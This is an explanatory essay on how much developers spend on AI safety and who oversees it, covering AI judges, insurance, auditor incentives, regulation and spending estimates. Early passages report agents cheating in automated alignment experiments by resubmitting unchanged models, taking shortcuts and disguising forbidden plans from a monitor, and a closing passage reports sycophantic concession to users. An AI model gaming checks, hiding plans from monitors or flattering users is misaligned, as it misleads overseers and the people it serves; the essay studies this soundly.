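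A judge is also more likely to miss an error that it would make itself. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies misstate the law. A judge that misses a tenth of those errors lets through one bad reply in every 200 replies. A judge that learned the same errors from the same websites as the chatbot might miss four-fifths of them, and let through one in every 25. Using several models as judges should help, but less if they were all trained on similar text. In the August study, the agents and the monitor that approved their code both ran on Opus 4.8.

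Models can also learn to satisfy the judge without doing what people wanted. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their chatbot harsh, or led it to tell users who had made offensive requests that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". In Anthropic's April experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and others had tried to disguise a forbidden plan.

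None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. Many important tasks in this research have no clear measure of success. An agent's work on them could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was aligned.

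People could audit a sample of the AI judge's decisions instead of checking everything. Auditing 1,000 decisions about short replies, at $17 each, would cost $17,000 and measure the judge's accuracy to within about three percentage points. The same audit for 16-hour tasks would cost $400,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But the auditors must be able to tell which decisions are right. If they are no better at this than the AI judge, they can't tell from a disagreement who made the mistake.

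### The decisions left to people

A few dozen people can write the principles that govern billions of replies. Agreeing on those principles may be harder. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redo them. Approving a release also takes few people, although they depend on evidence from others.

Choosing what to measure takes more work. Chen and colleagues' agents could start only after people had chosen several tests for each failure and confirmed that the tests worked. When agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Developers also have to replace tests that become too easy for better models, and new or rare failures may have no test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to correct them would take much longer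 than the study's half-hour runs.

Open-ended research is the most expensive kind of work to judge. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because grading them took experts days. At $150 an hour, three eight-hour days of grading would cost $3,600, more than the agent's whole allowance for model use. At three days per paper, a hundred agents that each finished a paper every six days would need 50 experts grading every day.

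Anthropic says the main bottleneck in alignment research is already moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. A developer could check whether AI labour is easing the human bottleneck or only moving it by counting all the expert hours behind each release, including those spent building tests and grading research. AI would be easing the bottleneck if those hours fell while models took on longer tasks and serious failures after release became no more common. It would only be moving the bottleneck if contractors compared fewer replies but the company needed more of the scarce people who can design a good test.

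A developer could also plant serious faults in long pieces of AI work, including kinds that its AI judge usually misses, and give people a fixed time to find them, with and without AI help. It could then see whether the help still made a difference once people had practised. For research, the developer could test its corrected models on failures that people discovered only after the correction. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with newer models, which should show whether agents are getting better at judging their own work.

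## The view that outside pressure must set the amount

The developer still decides how much supervision to pay for, whether people or machines do it. Supporters of outside pressure want to make neglect expensive or take the choice away from the developer. In the hotel example, a $1 million fix to the travel chatbot would save 10,000 hoteliers $300 each, but the developer has no financial reason to make it.

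A government could ban the chatbot until the developer fixes it. A court could make the developer compensate the hoteliers, and a law could require it to insure against such claims. An auditor could find the fault before release. An investor or large customer could refuse to do business until the fault is gone. All of these measures depend on information that the developer may not have or may prefer to keep quiet.

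### Rules and lawsuits

A minimum standard states what a developer must do before release, such as run certain tests or keep serious failures below a set rate. It works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. If a regulator catches one violation in ten, a developer that cares only about money will skip a $1 million fix unless the fine is above $10 million. The great advantage of a standard is that it can be enforced before anyone gets hurt. But the regulator has to know in advance which precautions work and check that the developer took them. In Tsoy's model, a compulsory minimum can raise safety investment, but a very strict one can drive away the provider or its customers.

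Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer and makes it pay for the harm that follows. The hotel fix becomes worth making once more than a third of the hoteliers can expect full compensation. A court can award compensation without a theory of AI safety, but it must find that harm occurred and that this developer's model caused it. Liability therefore works badly for harm that is thinly spread, has many causes or appears late. Asbestos, for example, injured people in the 1950s and 1960s, but the costly mass lawsuits came decades later.

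The liability rule also affects a developer's incentive to take precautions. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless. In theory, a court decides this by asking whether another dollar of precaution would have prevented more than a dollar of harm, but in practice, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, courts mostly compare the company with the best practice in its industry. A developer could then avoid liability for omitting a precaution that none of its rivals takes. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm however careful it was, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm prevented.

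Strict liability also leaves less for lawyers to argue about. A company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for instance by destroying records of what it knew. But neither legal rule can make a company pay more than it owns.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly bill. If the insurer can recognise careful developers and charges them less, safety work saves them money even before any accident happens. But cover also weakens the reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions increase care by more than the cover reduces it.

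Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research. He asks first whether developers take too little care for reasons an insurer could correct, and then whether insurers would actually correct them.

He finds plenty of such reasons at frontier developers, including the race for market share, safety research that benefits rivals, and overconfident founders. The companies also share a reputation. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not responsible. An insurer that covered every developer would lose money from an accident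 at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund research they could all use and to press the most careless one to improve. Similarly, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Trout had expected the main problem to be that developers could not pay for the harm they caused, but he changed his mind. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and the largest technology companies could pay that much themselves. In 2025 he was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Anthropic has since become much richer, with about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

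This also shows a limit of insurance. The cover would run out at losses the richest developers can already afford, but the losses they have too little reason to prevent are far larger. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, so a $5 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt them too. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the largest risks as well. That is plausible only if both have similar causes.

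The second step concerns the insurers. Frontier AI meets few of the conditions under which they do most to prevent harm:

| Insurers do more to prevent harm when | Does frontier AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| They cover a few large companies | Yes, because there are only a few frontier developers |
| They would bear much of the cost of a catastrophe | No, because current policies exclude or cap most such losses |
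| They specialise in the industry, or their customers own them | Not without a new insurer |
| Rival insurers cannot poach the customers they have made safer | Only if one insurer covers all the developers |
| The law on who pays is clear, strict and stable | No, because there is almost no relevant case law |
| They can tell careful companies from careless ones | Barely, because loss data are scarce and most experts work for developers |

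The nuclear industry meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on an engineering score. It also has a monopoly on some of the insurance the law requires. Research on pollution suggests the size of the risk matters too. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it.

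Insurers have a mixed record with unfamiliar dangers. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums, partly because policies excluded the worst cases. But the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught insurers unprepared. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even with poor data, but not one they have overlooked. AI could well produce dangers that insurers have overlooked.

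Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could measure the risk at a particular AI company. Trout largely agrees, but replies that an insurer can require specific protections without knowing exactly how much each one helps, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can also charge according to the scale of a developer's operations. This may lead a developer to deploy a risky system less widely, though it does not reward the developer for taking care.

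Developers cannot easily buy this sort of insurance today. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic says in its prospectus that insurers may lack the expertise and the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

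Trout therefore thinks a law would have to create the market. A loose law, requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, would change little. Insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require only the frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, and would ban them from using subsidiaries to provide it. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive pool if they did not.

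Such an insurer would probably influence developers more through its power to refuse cover than through its prices. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A 25% discount for excellent safety would save a developer $50 million, just over half a day's revenue for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. That would hardly persuade a developer to delay a release. But if developers could not legally operate without cover, an insurer that could refuse it would be close to a licensing authority.

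### Paying auditors to look

An auditor inspects a developer and reports to someone outside it. To be useful, the auditor needs access to the developer's model and records, and enough skill to recognise a danger that the developer missed or hid. Such skill is expensive. A developer that chooses its own auditor may also prefer one who doesn't look hard, and a government may be unable to tell good auditors from poor ones in advance.

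In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled how a government should pay auditors when it cannot tell good ones from poor ones. The published version (Bova, 2024) keeps the same payments. In the model, every AI company must hire a licensed auditor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Good auditing costs more, so before any government payment a good auditor earns 1 unit less than a poor one.

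The companies can see which kind of auditor they have. In the case that matters most, they behave safely under a good auditor and unsafely under a poor one. If a unit is $1 million and the government offers $1.2 million, the auditors' profits are:

| What the government pays for | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | −$1 million | $0 |
| Every audit | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
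| Catching an unsafe company | −$1 million | $0 |
| Every audit, unless the auditor missed unsafe behaviour | $0.2 million | $0 |

Paying auditors for catching unsafe companies fails because good auditors deter unsafe behaviour, which leaves them with no one to catch. The auditors then lose money and stop investing in good audits, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the scheme in the last row, the good auditor keeps the $1.2 million because the companies are safe, while the poor one has to give it back. Only this scheme makes good auditing more profitable than poor auditing. The payment must exceed the extra cost of a good audit, so $1.2 million is enough but $0.9 million would not be.

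Bova and colleagues add that auditors paid for finding violations might exaggerate or invent them. Publicly ranking auditors by the number of violations they find would create the same incentive if a high rank helped them win work.

The better scheme depends on somebody finding the faults that auditors miss. In the model, the government always does. If it found only half of them, a poor auditor would keep the payment half the time and earn $0.6 million on average, three times as much as a good one. With the payment at $1.2 million, the government would have to find more than 83% of missed faults for good auditing to pay better. If it still found only half, it could instead raise the payment above $2 million. Both the auditor and the government are most likely to miss faults that appear only in rare situations or when the AI believes nobody is watching.

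The companies also have to respond to good auditing. If they were unsafe whatever the auditor did, a good auditor would lose $0.28 million under payment for catches and $0.57 million under the other scheme. Even when companies do respond, some auditors in the simulations drifted back to poor work once the companies were behaving safely. The main simulations had 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, all copying their most successful peers. Bova reports that the benefits were weaker with around ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier. Auditors may also avoid a market in which one missed fault could put them out of business.

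### Investors and large buyers

An investor can make its money conditional on safety measures, such as outside tests before each release, and a large buyer can write similar terms into a contract. The developer must need the investor or buyer enough to agree, and they must be able to check that it keeps its promises.

Anthropic's filing suggests that most investors and customers have little power over it. A single share controlled by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company has enough cash to turn away a demanding investor for some time. About 250 customers paid it at least $10 million each in the year to September 2026, but $10 million is less than a thousandth of its revenue. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more power, since they brought in about 48% of revenue. They could require certain tests before listing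 a model. But these companies sell competing models, so they might set conditions that hurt a rival, or avoid setting any that their own models would fail.

Investors do learn about risks from the filing, since nearly a third of its 335 pages describe them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But they can't judge from a long list of risks which of two developers is more careful.

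Buyers mostly ask for protection against their own losses. A pension fund has broader interests because it owns part of many businesses. Suppose it owns 1% of an $800 billion developer and 1% of the companies that would lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe. It could lose $8 billion on the developer and $50 billion on the other companies. The fund should therefore want precautions that the developer's other owners would reject as too expensive, but with 1% of the shares it can't insist on them.

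### Capture, paperwork and escape

Critics argue that strict rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A requirement to spend $50 million on testing would cost Anthropic about half a day's revenue, but it would cost a start-up with annual sales of $100 million half a year's revenue. Large developers might welcome such a rule because it keeps out competitors. Supporters reply that a government can limit the most expensive duties to frontier developers, or scale them to the size of a company's operations. Either approach is reasonable if the worst dangers come from the most capable models, but less so if a small company can cause a disaster with a slightly older one.

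A related fear is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, so regulators, insurers and auditors would have to hire from the developers. Trout's proposed mutual would borrow the developers' engineers, as happens in the nuclear industry. He expects mutuals to be strict because each member pays for the others' accidents. But the members could agree on terms that a new competitor would struggle to meet. He would require the insurer to have a high financial rating, which should discourage it from charging too little but would not stop it from shutting out newcomers.

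Insurers might also lobby to weaken the liability laws that cost them money. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. He worries more that private oversight could leave governments without experts of their own. Bova and colleagues likewise want the government to keep monitoring AI companies itself, partly to prevent capture. Supporters can add that the alternative, in which developers judge their own safety, is hardly independent either.

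Oversight can also turn into paperwork. Bova distinguishes audits that check whether a company followed its procedures from those that measure a system's effects or investigate how it can fail. Current rules mostly call for checks on procedure, but only the others, which cost more, give direct evidence about the system. Insurers can make the problem worse. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused more on teaching them to avoid lawsuits than on how they treat their staff. A travel company could have a 200-page risk assessment and a chatbot that still tells guests to cancel their payments. An auditor would learn more by posing as a guest and reading the replies, but this takes more skilled human work, which is already scarce.

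Rules may also lag behind the technology. Governments know least about a technology when it is easiest to control, and by the time they understand it, people may depend on it too much to accept changes. This is the Collingridge dilemma. One answer is for the government to set the result it wants and let private auditors compete to find ways of testing for it. Bova and colleagues compared this with direct government regulation. The government regulator was better at stopping unsafe behaviour where the danger was serious, but it also slowed companies down where taking the risk would have been better for society. Private auditors slowed companies less in those cases because they stopped investing in good audits when these became unprofitable.

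The comparison depends heavily on which harms are counted. In one illustrative case, the risk of disaster is about 50% and skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast. Auditing would then mostly hold back work that is worth the risk under the model's assumptions. But the basic model includes only losses to the company that causes the disaster. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders, equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early, auditing looked much better.

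Finally, developers may move to a country with weaker rules. A government can respond by applying its rules to every model sold within its borders, wherever it was trained, and few companies would give up a large market to avoid some testing. But rules on sales don't protect against an accident in a foreign laboratory before a model goes on sale. To prevent that, governments would have to agree on common rules.

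Open models are harder to control, because anyone can download one, change it and run it privately. The developer cannot recall the copies, and an insurer cannot inspect every user. If rules made commercial models expensive, a travel company could switch to an open one. The hoteliers could still sue the travel company, so the company would have a reason to test the chatbot or pay someone else to. But they could not sue an anonymous user who ran the same model to send false cancellation advice to thousands of guests.

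## How much is spent, and how much is said to be needed

A government that wants to set the amount of safety work needs to know how much developers already do. No frontier developer appears to publish how much it spends on safety. Anthropic's September draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Developers that sell shares to the public don't necessarily disclose the figure either. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Epoch AI calculated from these accounts that computing for research took 45% of MiniMax's expenses and 59% of Z.ai's, while staff took 15% and 23%, but its breakdown has no line for safety.

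Outsiders have therefore counted people, computing power and published papers instead.

### Staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Mint, reported an estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff in total, at most about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to provide their own figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for the estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people whose work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure, or preventing them from worsening users' mental health.

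The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included some people a company might not count as safety staff, such as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. It also considered employees with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". But it probably missed people whose public profiles don't mention their safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide better ones. Anthropic said its estimated total of 119 "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risks, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

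This is a reasonable objection. If 2,000 of the other employees spent two days a week on safety, their time would equal that of 800 full-time staff, and the total would rise from 373 to 1,173, or nearly 11% of the workforce. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the true figure is closer to 3% or 11%.

A head count is also a poor guide to what the staff achieve. According to the column, roughly a dozen of DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000 did most of the protein-folding work that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize, and one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution. Research and rule-writing may need only a few very good people. But checking a fortnight of a chatbot's letters takes hours whoever does it, and the Glass.ai figure probably leaves out most of the contractors who do such work.

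### Computing power

The best-known promise to fund safety work came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much larger promise. If the company's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by mid-2026.

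OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to the promised share of computing power. OpenAI had published no schedule for providing the computing power and no record of what the team used, so outsiders could not hold the company to its promise.

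In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed regular figures on how developers use AI in research, oversee it and allocate computing power. It reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety. This category included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

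Anthropic calls the 6% conservative. When work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise. The figure covers one week, before developers moved more staff and computing power to safety later that summer. A large training run that week would have lowered safety's share even if the safety teams had worked as usual.

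News reports disagree about what a second number from the post, 12%, measures. Infobae, Business Today and The Indian Express all report it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of all research computing that AI-driven research used. Only the first reading concerns safety, and it would mean that Anthropic's agents do proportionately more safety work than the company as a whole. That reading has more support, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

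The 6% can be turned into a rough sum of money. Anthropic's public prospectus gives computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that about 60% of Anthropic's computing bill went on research and training, and the rest on serving customers. If that split still held, and the July week was typical, safety work used

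$8.95 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = about $320 million

of computing in six months. If research had fallen to 40% of the bill as customers multiplied, the answer would be about $215 million. Suppose also that each of the 119 safety staff costs $1 million a year, which is a guess. That adds $60 million for the half-year. The total would be around 2% of the $17 billion or so that Anthropic spent on running its business in that time.

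The 60% is the weakest part of this estimate, because Epoch AI's $9.7 billion total for 2025 now looks too low. Anthropic's draft prospectus put operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* in Business Standard.

Some costs of safety would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express. The company estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so its nine-month revenue was about $33 billion and these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of them probably broke rules that have little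 to do with safety, but turning away such customers sooner could still cost Anthropic more than all the computing its safety researchers use.

### Published research

Counts of published papers go back further than counts of staff or computing. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, of which 5%, or roughly 8,600, were about safety. The share in China was 1%. Worldwide, the annual number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

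Georgetown defined safety broadly to include subjects such as bias as well as catastrophic risks. A count limited to catastrophic risks would have been lower. Most of these papers predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not appear among the major contributors, so the study is mainly useful as history.

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a Gemini model to classify each by its title as safety work or not. The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

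Comments on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* weaken that conclusion. One reader said that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Finke agreed to prepare a new version. He had already warned that a blog post and an indexed paper are not equivalent, and that Anthropic's capability teams might simply have become more vocal.

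Commenters also raised a bigger problem with the method, which is that frontier developers publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a developer completes 100 projects, ten of them about safety. If it publishes eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, safety makes up 47% of its publications and 10% of its research. If it later publishes 18 more of the capability projects, safety's share of publications falls to 23%, although the research hasn't changed. Publication counts are therefore almost useless for estimating how developers divide their money, though they can show what developers want to discuss.

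### Governments and charities

Some safety work gets its money from outside the companies. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research. In 2025 the institute and its partners started the Alignment Project, a research fund that launched with £15 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Semafor reports that the foundation had also given more than $100 million to the Georgetown centre that produced the publication count, though the centre's work extends well beyond AI safety.

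These sums are small next to a developer's costs. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $49 million a day. Britain's £100 million would cover less than three days of that spending, the $40 million less than one day, and the Alignment Project's launch fund about ten hours. Later budgets may be larger, but they would have to be many times larger to change the comparison.

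Comparing outside money with all of Anthropic's computing is a little unfair, since most of that computing has nothing to do with safety. Outside money looks more substantial against the rough estimate of $215–320 million of safety computing in six months. It can also pay for work a developer has little reason to fund, such as a test that would embarrass the developer or a method that would mainly help its rivals.

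But money does not give an outside researcher access to the best models or to enough chips. Semafor's reporter argued that researchers who want computing on that scale have to work for the companies, and that legislators who care about safety might achieve more by paying for academic computing than by passing a comprehensive AI law. Such funding would help with experiments on large models, but not much with work that mainly needs an expert's time.

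### How the definition changes the share

A developer could report a safety share of 3% or 20% without changing anything it does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of how a developer might divide its computing. Of every 100 units, 64 go to research and development that improves capabilities, 4 to other research and development, and 4 to safeguard classifiers, which monitor customers' requests for misuse. The rest serves customers or stands idle.

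The 4 units of other research may include product work as well as safety. The 64 units may include some safety work, because Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities even slightly as capability work. Behavioural training that makes a model both more useful and less harmful would fall there. The table assumes that half of the other research is product work, and that a tenth of the capability research also makes models safer:

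| What counts as safety | Safety units | Compared with | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only research with no other purpose | 2 | 68 units of research | 2.9% |
| All research that does not improve capabilities | 4 | 68 units of research | 5.9% |
| The same, plus misuse monitoring | 8 | 72 units of research and monitoring | 11.1% |
| The same, plus capability research that also improves safety | 14.4 | 72 units of research and monitoring | 20.0% |

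The share under the broadest definition is seven times the share under the narrowest. Dividing by all 100 units instead would lower all the shares, which would then range from 2% to 14.4%.

Neither the narrowest nor the broadest definition in the table is obviously wrong. Someone worried about models that conceal their aims would want the narrow figure, because misuse monitoring and politer chatbots do little about that problem, while someone worried about the travel company's customers would include much of the behavioural training. People who quote a share should therefore say which definition they mean, particularly when they compare it with a target. To reach one-third, the developer in the example would need about 11 times as much safety work under the narrowest definition and less than twice as much under the broadest.

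### Estimates of what is needed

The most widely quoted target is in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), where Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They based the figure on their judgment that safety research was far behind. They did not calculate how much risk the money would remove or explain why a quarter would be too little.

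If Anthropic's 6% figure is right, it would have to multiply safety's share of its research computing by more than five to reach a third. On the assumptions used above, that would move about $1.5 billion of computing to safety every six months. Anthropic could afford this, as Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion. Taking chips and researchers from the next model would be harder. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also counted work on ethical use toward the third, so part of what Anthropic counts as capability work might qualify.

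*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority than it did, which supports more spending but does not indicate how much. The respondents know the technology, but they have no special knowledge of how much harm another billion dollars would prevent. They also answered in 2023, when developers were spending much less on everything.

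The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much spending is justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Economists infer from people's choices, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs, that Americans value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. If AI posed a 1% risk of death over two decades, spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, provided the spending worked. Jones found that spending at least 1% of output was justified in most of the cases he modelled, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

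For the United States, 1% of output is roughly $300 billion a year, several hundred times Anthropic's estimated spending on safety computing. Jones's figure covers everything society might do about the risk, including slowing AI down and losing some of its benefits, so it is not a proposed research budget. There aren't enough trained people to spend $300 billion a year on alignment research, so most of the money would probably go into bidding up their salaries.

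A larger share might also achieve less than its supporters hope. In Gan's scenario, developers that raised their share but kept racing still faced more than a 50% chance of catastrophe.

### Why no one can derive the right amount

Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that care is at its efficient level when a little more of it would cost as much as it is worth to society. He thinks developers do too little safety research, partly because of its large upfront costs. This suggests that the right amount is higher than the present one, but not how much higher.

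To find the amount, one would need to know how quickly spending reduces risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, so the expected loss is $50 billion. Suppose also that after spending x billion dollars, the remaining chance is

1% × e^(−x/k)

where k is the spending, in billions of dollars, that would remove 63% of the risk. Society should continue until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. That point is at x = k × ln(50/k), as long as k is below 50:

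| Spending that removes 63% of the risk (k) | Best amount to spend | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | $3.9 billion | 0.02% |
| $10 billion | $16.1 billion | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | $18.3 billion | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | Nothing | 1% |

A little safety work is enough if it is very effective, and society should buy more if it is less effective, unless it is so ineffective that it isn't worth buying at all. It would then be better to avoid the danger, for instance by not building the system. So if alignment turns out to be harder than expected, it doesn't follow that developers should spend more on it.

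Nobody knows k for AI, even roughly, and experts disagree about the chance of disaster. A single k is also too simple, because the money pays for very different things. Training a model to correct a known fault may bring quick, measurable gains if there is a good test for that fault, while research on models that hide their aims may produce no results for years and then turn out to matter most.

### The disclosure that would settle it

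It should be possible to find out how much is spent. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer record every computing job, including who ran it and which chips and data it used. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the result.

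Dean and Larsen suggest first publishing the figures in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to let in will monitor measures like the 6%. A developer could still cheat by running capability research on someone else's chips or by describing it as safety research. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points of total computing would be tolerable for a category that takes 64%, but it would make the figure useless for a category that takes 4%.

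The auditor would also need a definition. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers one designed to slow AI progress. The boundary is fuzzy, so Westover and Sheffield prefer to class doubtful work as capability work. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. Both choices suit their purpose, because a developer can't speed up its research much by mislabelling a small job. But an auditor who made the same choices would miss most of the work people do, such as a lawyer's day spent reading the travel chatbot's replies, which might cost $800 and use almost no computing.

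A disclosure about safety work would therefore have to include money and hours as well as computing. Developers would report separate spending figures for harm-related behavioural training, testing, monitoring, security and research. They would list work with more than one purpose on its own line, so that readers could apply their own definitions of safety work. The figures would include contractors, and an auditor would check a sample of the classifications.

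To learn how much is needed, people would also have to see what the spending achieved. Developers could report the serious failures they found before release and those discovered afterwards, on a common scale and adjusted for how much customers used the model. If developers that spent more on testing had fewer failures after release, year after year, researchers could begin to estimate k for those failures, though they would still have to guess k for a catastrophe that has never happened.

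## Whether users and business customers reward better behaviour

Developers would need less pushing to fund this work if customers rewarded them for it. Whether customers do depends on what counts as a reward. The travel customer might tell a pollster that she wants honest advice from chatbots. She might also give a thumbs-up to reply A, which assures her that she will win in court, a minute after reading it. Next summer she might book with whichever company is cheapest. She would be sincere each time, but a developer that followed her ratings would train a different chatbot from one that followed her poll answer, and it would learn almost nothing from her booking about which chatbot she preferred.

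### How approval ratings can train flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now old. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

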